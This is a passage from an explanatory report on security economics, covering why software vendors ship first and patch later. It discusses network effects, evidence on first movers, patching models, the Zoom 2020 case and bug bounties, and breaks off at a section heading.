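# Market incentives to ship first and secure later, in software and in AI

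## The claim that insecure software is a rational choice

Security economics studies how incentives affect the security of computer systems. Its best-known claim is that software vendors know how to build products that resist attack better but often do not build them, because the market rewards releasing early and repairing later.

The Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* (*Science*, 2006) that most commercial software contains flaws its makers could easily have prevented. Customers reward new features and companies that reach a market first or already dominate it. Secure code needs slow testing and a simple design, so making a product safer delays its release and limits its features.

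Calling insecure software a rational choice means only that the choice benefits the company making it, given the incentives that company faces. It may still harm customers and bystanders. Bruce Schneier (2002) argued in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that good security is expensive, delays the product, removes functions and annoys users, while poor security brings occasional bad press and perhaps the loss of a few customers. He concluded that a smart vendor will "talk big about security, but do as little as possible".

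Schneier gave no figures for either side of that comparison, so his conclusion depends on how well he estimated the two. If he is right, behaviour should change when the costs change. His example was the firewall, a filter between a company's network and the internet. By his account, companies bought firewalls because auditors started to demand them, even though staff installed most of them too badly to do much good.

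### The terms

A vulnerability is a product defect that an attacker can use, such as a fault in a phone's lock screen that lets a thief in without the passcode. A patch is a change the maker sends out to repair a defect in copies already in use. Most people know patches as the updates their phones install overnight.

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Economics*, recalls that 40 to 50 start-ups were building social networks in the mid-2000s. Once Facebook pulled ahead, young people had to join it because their friends and the party invitations were there.

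Lock-in is the hold a vendor has over customers who would have to spend money to leave, and the switching cost is the amount they would have to spend. The same chapter gives the example of a firm of 100 people who use Microsoft Office at $150 a copy. The firm could save $15,000 by moving to a free program, but it will move only if installing the program, retraining the staff and converting the files cost less than that. If they cost more, Microsoft can raise its price.

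An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale. Anderson's example is a coal fire, which heats one house and sends its smell and ash next door. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one's product causes. Tyre makers are liable, and Schneier complained in 2002 that Firestone would have to pay for one systemic flaw in a tyre while Microsoft paid nothing for several such flaws a week in an operating system.

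### Anderson's paper of 2001

The argument took its lasting form in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, a short paper presented at a conference in December 2001. Anderson held that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to technical flaws. He was opposing what he called a common view, that the problem is technical and can be solved with better rules for file access, mathematical proofs that cryptographic protocols work, approved firewalls and better intrusion detection. Schneier (2004), in *Computer Security and Liability*, went further and denied that information security was a technological problem at all. He wrote that if the economics were fixed, everything else would follow.

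Anderson's opening evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud despite spending less on security. The comparison covers only four countries, and their banks surely differed in other ways, but it fits the rule Anderson drew from it, that trouble is likely wherever the party who could protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

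He then turned to software. A program gains value as more people adopt it, its first copy may cost millions while later copies cost almost nothing, and its users find it expensive to switch. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a vendor has to get in quickly. Anderson traced what people called the Microsoft philosophy to this pressure: "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He called it perfectly rational behaviour in many markets with network effects, whereas cynics blamed a moral failing in Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. The claim doesn't cover every market. A company that writes a program for a single hospital has much less reason to hurry, because no rival is racing it to a mass market.

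The same reasoning applies to a complaint Anderson had heard from consultants, that their clients wanted only as much security as could be had in a week for $10,000. He thought this reflected more than stupid management. A vendor that wants its system to dominate must also please the outside companies that write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. He believed this was why Windows 95 and 98 had almost no security.

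Buyers do not correct this, because they cannot judge how secure a product is. Anderson took the point from the economist George Akerlof, who described a "market for lemons" in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so sellers of good cars leave the market. Official evaluations might have helped, but under the schemes of the time vendors paid for them and could choose the most lenient laboratory.

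Anderson also asked whether a vendor can "get it right" by repairing one bug after another, and his answer was pessimistic. Suppose a large product contains a million bugs, and a tester finds any given one once in a billion hours on average. Testers then find one bug for every 1,000 hours of work. An attacker who works 1,000 hours a year finds one bug a year. A defender with ten million hours finds 10,000, but that is only 1 per cent of the total, so the chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug is about one in a hundred. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, an error that overstates the defender's chances.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred times as many hours, which is still a hundredth of what the defender spends.

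The calculation treats bugs as independent and equally hard to find. In a later textbook chapter, Anderson presents that as a simple starting model and asks whether real software is like it. In 2001, he considered a remedy that engineers had understood since the early 1970s, which was to make the part of a system that security depends on small enough to find the bugs in it. He did not expect platform vendors to do this soon, because it would make programs harder to write for their systems, which they had an incentive to avoid.

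The paper relies on cases and borrowed theory and does not test its claim about vendors statistically. Anderson and Moore conceded in 2006 that in many cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is. The claim that vendors "know how" to do better therefore means only that they know which methods produce fewer holes, not how many holes remain. Low spending on security is also not in itself a market failure. Schneier has been as willing to ask whether people spend too much on keeping hackers out as whether they spend too little. If customers understood the risk and preferred the cheaper product, and nobody else was harmed, a vendor who sold it to them would have done nothing wrong.

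### How the field began

In *Security Economics*, a personal history of the subject, Anderson (2012) gives much of the credit to the economist Hal Varian. Anderson had long wondered why American banks spent less on security than British ones while carrying more of the liability for fraud. When the two met for dinner in May 2000, Varian recognised this as a case of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

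A few days later Varian sent him a draft column for the *New York Times*. Early that year attackers had taken over large numbers of other people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. According to Anderson's 2001 account, Varian observed that someone who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computer would hardly spend $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. He proposed that the operators of the networks the traffic came from should bear the cost, since they could put pressure on their users.

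Traces of the idea had appeared earlier. In 1991 the US National Research Council published a report with a chapter on why the security market had not worked well, and in 1998 Andrew Odlyzko remarked that both Microsoft and the internet had succeeded by appealing to developers. Schneier (2006), in *It's the Economy, Stupid*, says that he and Anderson seem to have stumbled on the idea independently at about the same time.

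The December 2001 talk drew about 17 listeners, though an earlier presentation that October had a larger audience. By then the September 11 attacks had drawn attention to security from people who had never thought much about it. In June 2002 Anderson and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) at Berkeley, and attendance doubled the following year. WEIS scheduled its twenty-fifth meeting for June 2026, again at Berkeley. Its subjects now extend well beyond software vendors. The *Call for Papers* for that meeting lists ransomware, insurance against cyberattacks and the economics of privacy alongside the discovery and patching of vulnerabilities.

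Officials now make the original claim too. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told a conference in 2024 that companies know how to build secure technology but the market gives them no incentive to do it, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO*. The Record, a news site, quotes the agency's view that customers, insurers, government and wider society, not vendors, bear the cost of spending too little on security. These are judgements by people who deal with the results, not measurements.

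### The five conditions

Anderson's argument rests on five conditions, though he never set them out as a list, and each can hold in one market and fail in another.

1. Being first pays. Early entry brings a lasting gain in market share or profit, so every month of extra testing has a price.
2. Repair after release is cheap. A software vendor can send a patch to millions of copies for little more than the cost of writing it, whereas a carmaker with a faulty brake has to get the cars back into garages.
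3. Harm arrives late enough to repair first. Some time passes between the release of a product and serious damage from its defects, and the vendor can use that time.
4. Buyers cannot see security. Customers who cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one will not pay more for it.
5. Others bear much of the harm. When an attack succeeds, most of the loss falls on someone other than the vendor.

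The 2001 paper argues at length that being first is profitable, that buyers cannot judge security, and that the losses fall on people other than the vendor. It says much less about the cost of repair and the timing of harm. But planning to get it right by version 3 only makes sense if version 3 is cheap to deliver and customers can survive versions 1 and 2.

The conditions about buyers and about other people's losses are easy to confuse. Schneier (2007), in *Paying the Cost of Insecure Software*, calls the whole cost of insecure software an externality because vendors do not pay it. Under the strict definition, a customer's own losses are not an externality, since the customer was party to the sale. Better information might be enough to correct that problem, because a customer who could see the risk would pay less or buy elsewhere, but it would not help the owner of a website that strangers'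 computers have flooded with traffic.

This report examines each condition first in software, where there is a quarter of a century of evidence, and then in AI. The comparison requires distinguishing security, which is resistance to attackers, from AI safety, which also covers harm from a system's own behaviour and from people who misuse it. A thief who copies a model's files has breached its security. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient when nobody has attacked it, that is a safety failure but not a security failure.

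## Network effects and the reward for being first

Of the five conditions, the claim that being first pays has the most economic theory behind it. Anderson based his argument on network effects, high fixed costs with low marginal costs, and switching costs. He drew these three market features from *Information Rules* (1998), a textbook by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

Network effects helped the PC beat Apple's Mac. Once developers believed that the PC would outsell the Mac, they wrote programs for the PC first and for the Mac later, if at all. The wider choice of programs drew more buyers to the PC, which drew more developers, until the Mac had lost most of its markets. Such a loop can be slow to start. Credit cards took almost two decades to catch on, because shops had little use for a card that few customers carried.

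A program that costs $10 million to write costs its maker $100 a copy if it sells 100,000 copies but only $1 a copy if it sells ten million, so the bigger seller can undercut the smaller one and still make money. If two firms sell much the same program and compete only on price, the price falls towards marginal cost, the cost of making one more copy. For software that is almost nothing, so neither firm recovers what it spent writing the program, and firms therefore want customers who cannot easily leave.

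In the standard result that Anderson cites, a customer base is worth what it would cost all the customers to switch to a competitor. Suppose a rival offers an equally good program at cost, and switching would cost each user $50 in retraining and file conversion. The existing vendor can charge each user up to $50 more than the rival does before they leave, so a base of a million users is worth $50 million. This calculation assumes that everyone faces the same switching cost and that the rival's program is no better, but it shows why vendors work hard to make leaving expensive. Sloan's *Economics of Information Security*, course slides drawn largely from a 2007 lecture by Anderson, gives the example of a person with $3,000 worth of songs on a $300 iPod.

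Anderson and Moore point out in *Information Security Economics* that any one of these features can produce a dominant firm, and that the three together make one more likely. Each early sale spreads the cost of writing the program over more copies, makes the program more useful to the next buyer, and adds a customer who will find it hard to switch.

### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose buyers value a program at its quality plus one dollar for every 10,000 people who already use it. A hasty firm writes a program whose quality is worth $50 to a buyer. A careful firm tests for longer and produces a safer program whose quality is worth $60. If both go on sale on the same day at the same price, everyone buys the safer program. But if the hasty firm sells first and has 100,000 users by the time the careful firm's program goes on sale, those users add $10 to the value of its program, and new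 buyers value the two equally.

Now let the hasty firm sign up 20,000 users a month for as long as it has the market to itself.

| Careful firm's delay | Hasty firm's users by then | Value of hasty program | Value of safer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 80,000 | $58 | $60 |
| 5 months | 100,000 | $60 | $60 |
| 6 months | 120,000 | $62 | $60 |

If the careful firm ships four months late, it still wins new buyers, and its lead widens as its user count rises. If it ships six months late, the hasty firm's program is worth $2 more to buyers, so the next 20,000 choose it, and a month later it leads by $4. The careful firm can then sell only by cutting its price by more than $2, plus another $2 for each month it waits. If the hasty firm's 120,000 users would each have to spend $50 to switch, that user base is worth $6 million.

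The example assumes that buyers look only at today's number of users and that the two programs cannot share a network. If the careful firm's program could open files made with the other one, so that each user counted towards both, the safer program would win whenever it appeared. The example also assumes that buyers can see all $10 of the extra safety. If they notice only $3 of it, a lead of 30,000 users is enough to outweigh that $3, and the hasty firm has that lead in six weeks.

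### Courting the developers

Anderson attributed the weak security of Windows to Microsoft's need to please outside developers. He thought companies with successful networks try even harder to attract developers than to attract users.

Unlike Windows 95 and 98, Windows NT, which Microsoft sold mainly to businesses, had access controls. These rules decide which users and programs may read or change each file. Programs could easily get round them, because most either ran with administrator privilege, which lets a program change almost anything on the machine, or needed users to turn on system services that were just as dangerous.

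Programs that run with administrator privilege are easier to write, because the programmer doesn't have to work out which files the program needs or handle the errors that appear when the system refuses a request. But an attacker who takes control of such a program gains the same power over the machine. Under strict controls, some developers would have written for another system instead, so Anderson concluded that mandatory security would have made Windows less valuable.

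The same reasoning suggests that vendors will push the work of security onto users. Anderson thought this might partly explain the popularity of public key cryptography, a form of encryption that doesn't require the two sides to share a secret in advance. It can make developers' work simpler while leaving ordinary users with keys and certificates that they are neither able nor willing to manage.

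Anderson and Moore argue that once a vendor dominates its market, it may add more security than customers need, in a form that makes leaving harder. Anderson's example was Passport, a Microsoft service that let people sign in to many websites with one password. About 40 million people used it in 2001. Participating sites could pool data about their shoppers, so each new site made the service more valuable to the others. At first, the sites also had to run Microsoft's web server software. Passport kept all its users' credit card details in one place, which made it a huge target.

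The explanation about developers fits the facts, but Anderson inferred Microsoft's motive from the result. Microsoft also wanted older programs to keep running on Windows 95, and a home computer with one owner seemed to have little need for rules about who could read which files. Sloan's slides make the bolder claim that any company that won the market for PC operating systems would have done the same, which can't be tested. Microsoft made security a priority in 2002, when it had long been dominant.

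### Zoom in 2020

The video-meeting company Zoom shows how late security fixes affected a firm that had already won its users. It reported that its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, as offices and schools closed during the pandemic.

Much of Zoom's appeal was that anyone could join a meeting by clicking a link, but that ease also caused some of its security failures. Many meetings had no password, and strangers broke into them to shout abuse or show pornography. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that in 2018 Zoom had secretly installed a web server on Mac computers that let its program start without the warning Apple's browser would otherwise have shown. The server stayed on the machine after the user deleted Zoom. The FTC also alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption,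 which only the people in a meeting can undo, while keeping keys that could have let it access what customers said.

On 1 April 2020 Zoom's founder, Eric Yuan, apologised and stopped work on new features for 90 days so that all the company's engineers could work on security and privacy. Zoom soon turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default, and in October it began offering real end-to-end encryption. Some customers left. New York City's schools banned Zoom in April but allowed it again in May. By late April Zoom counted 300 million participants a day.

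A settlement the FTC announced in November 2020 required Zoom to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments every other year for 20 years. It imposed no fine, and two of the five commissioners voted against it. In 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of its users. Its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2021 was about $2.65 billion, more than four times the previous year's, so the payment was roughly 3 per cent of a year's sales.

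That sum leaves out the cost of going 90 days without new features while Microsoft and Google were improving their own meeting services. Demand in 2020 was also so unusual that Zoom might have grown despite almost any security failure. Still, much as Anderson would have predicted, Zoom gained users first and improved its security afterwards.

Zoom, however, is a poor example of a first mover. It launched its service in 2013, when Skype was ten years old and Cisco's WebEx was even older. Both had large networks of users, but Zoom overtook them.

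### How often first movers win

Before 1993, most research found that pioneers do well, with market shares of about 30 per cent on average. Much of it relied on databases of surviving companies that had reported their own order of entry. In one database, 52 per cent of firms called themselves pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used books and periodicals to reconstruct the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Where they could, they relied on accounts written while each market was young, so that pioneers that had since disappeared would be counted. They identified the first seller in 36 of the categories. Of these pioneers, 47 per cent had failed, meaning that the original brand was no longer on sale in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent, and only 11 per cent of them still led their markets. The average share among surviving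 pioneers was 19 per cent, which suggests that leaving out the failures accounted for about half of the gap between the old average share and the new one.

Golder and Tellis also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when a market first grew fast. Only 8 per cent of these firms had failed, their average share was 28 per cent, and 53 per cent still led. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. In personal computers, the pioneer was MITS, which began selling in 1975, and the leader at the time of the study was IBM, which entered in 1981.

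The comparison is biased toward early leaders, because a firm is called one only if it succeeded. The sample also includes many products, such as canned milk and razors, where one person's purchase doesn't benefit the next buyer. But pioneers did no better in telephones, fax machines, video recorders, video games and personal computers, the five categories with the most obvious network effects. Bell, in telephones, was the only pioneer of the five that still led, and it had needed a patent settlement that cost it 20 per cent of its revenue for 17 years.

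These figures measure market share, not profit. A pioneer that later failed may have earned a good return while it had no competition. Golder and Tellis suggested that firms rush because the reward for success is large enough to justify poor odds.

Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win?*, tested network effects more directly by following 19 markets, most of them for personal computer software, through the 1980s and 1990s. They measured a product's network by its market share over the previous three years, and its quality by scores that two trained raters derived from reviews in computer magazines.

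The study found that market leaders kept their position for 3.8 years on average. In 88 per cent of the 34 cases where one product overtook another in market share, the overtaking product was already better or had recently become so. Microsoft's Excel reached the PC in 1987, when Lotus led the spreadsheet market. Reviewers rated Excel higher from 1989, and it passed Lotus in sales in 1993. In personal finance software, where people seldom exchange files, the better product took the lead in two years.

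Tellis and colleagues explain this by supposing that some buyers care about quality and others copy their colleagues. If enough colleagues have chosen well, the copiers also end up with the better product, so a network can help that product spread faster. Products with larger networks tended to have larger market shares, but those networks delayed better products without stopping them. The researchers concluded that firms may need to put quality ahead of speed.

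Several marketing scholars replied in the same issue. Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, pointed out that the study could include only launched products. If a firm had a better program but gave up because it judged a network too strong to beat, that program never entered the data. He also offered Windows as a counterexample, because it and its predecessor, DOS, had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than the Macintosh or Linux. Tellis and colleagues had counted the move from DOS to Windows as a change of leader, although Microsoft sold both.

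Steven Shugan defended hurrying for a reason that applies even in markets without network effects. Each new product raises the standard that the next one must meet, so a firm that takes its time may end up with nothing worth selling. His example was 3dfx, once the leading maker of video cards, which went bankrupt after its next generation of cards came out several months late.

The figure of 3.8 years is probably also too low. For most of the markets, it matches the length of the record divided by the number of leaders, which assumes that the last leader lost its lead when the data ended. Word and Excel were the last leaders in their markets, and both stayed ahead long afterwards. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the analysis on American video games from 1995 to 2007 and again found that both quality and networks mattered, but that the strength of each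 changed over the life of a generation of products.

### Whether lock-in is a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis question what people mean when they say that a market is locked in. Often people mean only that early choices limit later ones, which is true of any economy with long-lasting machinery and need not do harm. Sometimes a choice that was sensible at the time turns out badly. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if people passed up a better option that was both known and feasible.

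They illustrate this with the two rival home video formats, VHS and Beta. If Beta's advantages emerged only after VHS had won, buyers were unlucky, but the market had not failed. It failed only if buyers could have known from the start that Beta was better, or if everyone would now gain from switching and there was a workable way to get them to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was inferior. They also dispute the most famous case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, whose critics claimed that a typist could recover the cost of learning a better layout within ten days. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior products had no empirical support in private markets.

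Liebowitz and Margolis's test is hard to fail, because they see no error if getting everyone to switch together would cost more than it gained, however much people regret the original choice. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, describes how new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured a different one. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard that may have been efficient, but whoever built the first line still decided the gauge for those that joined it.

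Anderson's argument requires only that early leads be expensive to overturn. He called his account simplified and referred readers to Liebowitz and Margolis for the controversies.

The evidence fits the idea that a firm gathering users while a market is growing can hold them for some years against a better product. Lotus stayed ahead for four years after reviewers came to prefer Excel, long enough for a vendor to release several new versions. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the first entrant keeps the market, but a vendor that believes this claim will hurry even if it is wrong. The markets that Tellis and colleagues studied rewarded qualities that magazine reviewers could judge, such as speed and ease of use. They give no evidence that a program would have overtaken its rivals by being harder to attack.

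## Patching and the choice of a release date

A vendor that hurries to win users sells them a program with more bugs. The cost to the vendor depends largely on how much it must then spend on fixing the program. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software firm that can release a buggy program early or test it for longer, and can also invest in repairs after release.

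Arora and colleagues started from the fact that a patch, like the program itself, costs almost nothing to copy. The vendor pays to find the cause of a bug, write the change and check that it breaks nothing else, and this costs the same for a thousand copies as for ten million. A vendor with more customers therefore gains more from each patch, and if it expects to patch a lot later, it has less reason to test now. The researchers concluded that a larger market leads a vendor to release earlier, with more bugs, and to fix them afterwards.

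### How the trade-off works

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers and plainer equations than the economists' own, shows the steps. A program is worth *v* dollars a month to each buyer until it becomes obsolete in month *T*. The vendor chooses the month of release, *t*, and the share of the remaining bugs that it will repair afterwards, *p*. The number of bugs left at release, *B(t)*, falls the longer the vendor tests. Each bug that the vendor never repairs costs each buyer *c* dollars. A buyer will then pay at most

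*v* × (*T* − *t*) − *c* × (1 − *p*) × *B(t)*

A vendor with *N* buyers earns *N* times that amount, minus what it spends on patches. With each extra month of testing, every buyer loses a month's use of the program, worth *v*. The testing also removes some bugs, and each bug removed is worth *c* × (1 − *p*) to every buyer. Patching lowers the value of removing bugs before release, because the vendor would have repaired some of them later anyway.

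Suppose a program is worth $10 a month and each unrepaired bug costs a buyer 12 cents. The program starts with 1,600 bugs, and testers find half of the remaining bugs each month.

| Month of testing | Bugs found | Bugs left | Gain per buyer with no patches | Gain per buyer if the vendor will patch half the bugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | $96 | $48 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | $48 | $24 |
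| 3 | 200 | 200 | $24 | $12 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | $12 | $6 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | $6 | $3 |

The vendor keeps testing as long as another month of testing is worth more to each buyer than the $10 that the delay costs. Without patches, it tests for four months and releases the program with 100 bugs. If it plans to patch half of the remaining bugs, it releases after three months with 200 bugs and later repairs 100 of them. Buyers end up with 100 unrepaired bugs in both cases, but with patches they get the program a month sooner, so each will pay $10 more for it.

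Whether patching is worthwhile then depends on the number of buyers. If the patches cost $2 million, a vendor with 100,000 buyers would gain only $1 million from them and does better to test for the fourth month. A vendor with a million buyers would gain $10 million, so it releases early. Early release and patching also reinforce each other, since a vendor gains more from patching a buggier release, and a vendor that is good at patching can accept more bugs at release. The same three economists had called early entry and investment in patching strategic complements in a 2003 working paper of the same title.

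A maker of physical goods has to pay to repair each item. If repairs cost $15 an item, the extra $10 from each buyer would not cover them, whether the firm had a thousand buyers or ten million. At $5 an item, repairs would be worthwhile in both cases. The number of buyers doesn't affect the decision because the cost and the gain both grow in proportion to sales. Arora and colleagues likewise found that market size doesn't affect how good a physical product its maker chooses to build. They also found that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist in physical goods does, and spends more on maintaining it after release.

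### A vendor, a carmaker and people outside the sale

Suppose a software vendor finds a serious bug just before launch. Fixing it first would delay the launch by three months and lose $6 million in sales, while patching it afterwards would cost $2 million, however many copies were sold. A carmaker that found a fault at the same stage would also lose $6 million by waiting, but fixing it after launch would mean recalling 2 million cars at $50 each, or $100 million in total.

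| Who counts the cost | Release now, repair later | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | $2 million | $6 million |
| Carmaker | $100 million | $6 million |
| Software vendor plus outsiders who suffer $10 million of harm | $12 million | $6 million |

The software vendor saves $4 million by releasing now, while the carmaker saves $94 million by waiting. The carmaker would release now only if a three-month delay cost it more than $100 million, which is possible for a popular car but is a much higher threshold than the software vendor's.

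Carmakers can escape that bar when the fault is in software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States over concerns about Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and made the repair by sending them a software update. A carmaker that can do this has the same reason as a software vendor to release early, at least for the parts of the car that an update can fix.

The last row of the table adds people who never bought the program. Suppose that before the patch arrives, attackers use the bug to take over customers' computers and flood other companies' websites, costing those companies $10 million. Counting everyone's losses, early release now costs $12 million and waiting costs $6 million, so the vendor ought to wait. But the vendor's own costs are still $2 million for early release and $6 million for waiting, so it releases now. It would wait only if it had to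 pay more than 40 per cent of the outsiders' losses.

The vendor makes this choice fully aware of the bug and the damage it will do. If the same $10 million of harm fell on buyers who understood the risk, they would pay that much less for the program, and the vendor would wait.

### Why a monopolist may release too late

Arora and colleagues also found that a software monopolist releases its program later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, which seems to contradict the usual complaint that software is rushed to market.

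The reason is that a monopolist sells to too few customers. Suppose that 150,000 businesses would pay about $450 for the program in the first table, and 150,000 households about $50. If the vendor must charge everyone the same price, it would take in $15 million by selling to everyone at $50, or $67.5 million by selling only to the businesses at $450, so it charges $450. With 150,000 customers, releasing a month earlier and patching would bring in only $1.5 million more, which doesn't cover the $2 million cost of the patches. The vendor therefore tests for four months and releases the program with 100 bugs.

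An extra copy costs nothing to make, so society would do best if the households had the program too. Getting it a month sooner would then be worth $10 to each of 300,000 users, or $3 million in all, and the patches would be worth their cost. The best plan for society is to release after three months with 200 bugs and patch half of them.

This argument assumes that every cost of a bug falls on a buyer, that buyers know about it and pay less because of it, and that a patch undoes the damage. Dropping any of these assumptions can reverse the result. In the example, society gains only $1 million from the earlier release, so if the extra bugs did more than $1 million of harm to outsiders before the patch arrived, four months of testing would be better for society. A vendor with a million business customers would earn $8 million more by releasing early and patching, so it would release too soon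 even if outsiders lost $20 million.

Buyers' ignorance has a similar effect. If buyers notice only a quarter of the 12 cents that each bug will cost them, they behave as if it cost 3 cents. The vendor then stops testing after two months and releases the program with 400 bugs, even if it has no plan to patch any of them.

The assumption about patches fits security bugs especially badly. A patch can stop a program from crashing, but it can't retrieve data that a thief has already copied, and it does nothing for users who never install it. Attackers also prefer popular programs, and Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) build their model of internet security around the idea that a larger network gives hackers more reason to look for holes. If they are right, a large market spreads the cost of a patch over more copies but also makes the weeks before the patch more dangerous for each user.

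### Two competing firms

The 2003 working paper added a second firm to the model. When two firms compete, the one whose program offers buyers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its program has more bugs at first, but customers are still better off because they can use it sooner and the firm spends more on patches.

The simplified version gives part of the reason. If a program is worth $20 a month to each buyer instead of $10, a month's delay costs twice as much. Its maker then stops testing after three months even if it plans no patches, because a fourth month would gain each buyer only $12. A rival adds to the pressure to release early, since buyers who would have waited for a monopolist's program can buy the rival's instead. A reviewer who counted bugs on release day could easily recommend the worse of the two products.

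Competition can therefore help or harm, depending on who suffers from the bugs. If buyers bear all the harm and can foresee it, a monopolist releases too late, and competition moves the release date earlier, toward the best one. If much of the harm falls on outsiders and a monopolist already releases too soon, competition makes the release even earlier.

These theoretical results are hard to check because vendors seldom reveal how much testing they skipped. Patch dates are easier to collect. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several vendors shared and found that how long a vendor took to patch depended on both direct rivals and vendors in other markets that had the same flaw.

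### Software that the vendor runs itself

Many vendors now provide software as a service, which means they run the program on their own servers and customers use it over the internet instead of installing a copy. The vendor then bears more of the cost of defects in its software. If an accounting program crashes on a customer's computers, the customer's staff have to get it working again, but if it crashes on the vendor's servers, the vendor's staff have to.

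*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) uses a model to compare vendors that run their own software with vendors whose customers run it. In the model, a vendor that runs its own software pays more of the cost of defects, yet it releases the software earlier and with more defects, repairs a smaller share of them, and earns a larger profit.

One possible explanation is that defects cost less in total when a single firm deals with them. If a fault stops a program once a month and 1,000 customers each pay an employee $50 to restart it, the fault costs them $50,000 a month, and they will pay less for the program. A patch that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in two months. If the vendor runs the program instead, and one of its engineers can restart it for everyone for $500, the same patch would take more than 16 years to pay for itself. The vendor then bears the whole cost of the fault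 but has little reason to fix it, or to delay the release to look for it.

Choudhary and Zhang also found that the hosted vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than would be socially efficient, even though it leaves more than a traditional vendor does. Some defects cost more to fix than the fix is worth, so a model in which vendors release buggy products does not necessarily show that they should have tested more.

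The model divides the costs of defects between the vendor and its customers, but a break-in can also harm other people. Hosting also gathers many customers' data in one place, which made Microsoft's Passport such a large target. A hosted vendor may fix crashes cheaply and still do too little about holes that let a thief into all its customers' accounts at once. The same applies to AI models that developers run on their own servers, and it is also unclear whether a developer can repair an AI model as easily as a program.

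### Customers as testers

A vendor that releases early also gains a large number of unpaid testers. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting on Software Release and Pricing* (August and Niculescu, 2013) studies how this affects the release date. Many programs send the vendor a report when they crash, with details of the computer they were running on. These details help because a vendor's own testers often can't reproduce a failure that depends on a particular mix of hardware and other programs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, told customers in 2002 that error reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of the errors in Office XP with a single large update.

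In August and Niculescu's model, the rate at which bugs are found is proportional to the number still hidden. Before release, the firm's testers find a constant fraction of the hidden bugs each month. For simplicity, the model assumes the firm stops testing on release day. After that, only users find bugs, at a rate that grows with the number who send in reports. If the testers find a tenth of the hidden bugs each month and every 10,000 reporting users find a hundredth, users find bugs faster than the testers did once more than 100,000 of them send in reports. A program that sells quickly soon reaches that number, but releasing a slow-selling program early leaves its bugs hidden for longer than continued testing would.

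Bugs also annoy users, and each month the firm loses goodwill in proportion to the number of bugs multiplied by the number of users. A bug does far more harm to the firm's reputation if it survives until the program has a million customers than if users report it when there are only 1,000.

August and Niculescu showed that when customers report more bugs, a firm should sometimes release later rather than earlier, because it has to process the bugs they find. This matters most for firms with poor development methods, which have many more bugs. August and Niculescu cite 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code for companies on the lowest of five standard levels of software development, and 1.05 for companies on the highest. In a system of 40 million lines, the size they give for Windows XP Professional, those rates would mean 300,000 and 42,000 defects. If users become better at reporting bugs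 and processing costs are large compared with the loss of goodwill, a firm on a low level does better to release later and find some of the bugs itself.

Crash reports reveal ordinary faults much better than they reveal security holes. A user who types a letter or prints a page will rarely trigger a bug that needs a specially constructed file, the kind an attacker makes. But an attack that fails can crash the target computer. By studying crash reports in 2008, Microsoft discovered a serious hole in Windows and learned that attackers were already using it.

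To find such holes before attackers do, many vendors now run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting holes privately. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a vendor that chooses both its release date and the size of its rewards. In the model, friendly and malicious hackers race to find each severe hole, and a higher reward makes the friendly ones work harder and win more often. The remaining holes are then expected to do less damage, so the vendor gains less from each extra month of testing and releases earlier.

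Gal-Or and colleagues warn against reading this as a general rule. It is most plausible for a vendor that gains a lot from launching early and can check reports and release safe repairs without a backlog. AI tools can speed up patch writing, but they also increase the number of reports to check. The researchers advise vendors to run bounties in addition to careful testing.

Vendors can also continue their own testing after launch. Gal-Or and colleagues describe a 2012 model by Jiang and others in which a firm that does this releases earlier, with more bugs, but its customers experience fewer failures over the program's life. The firm can sell the program while its testers are still finding bugs, so it doesn't have to delay the release to keep testing.

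### Whether late repair costs more

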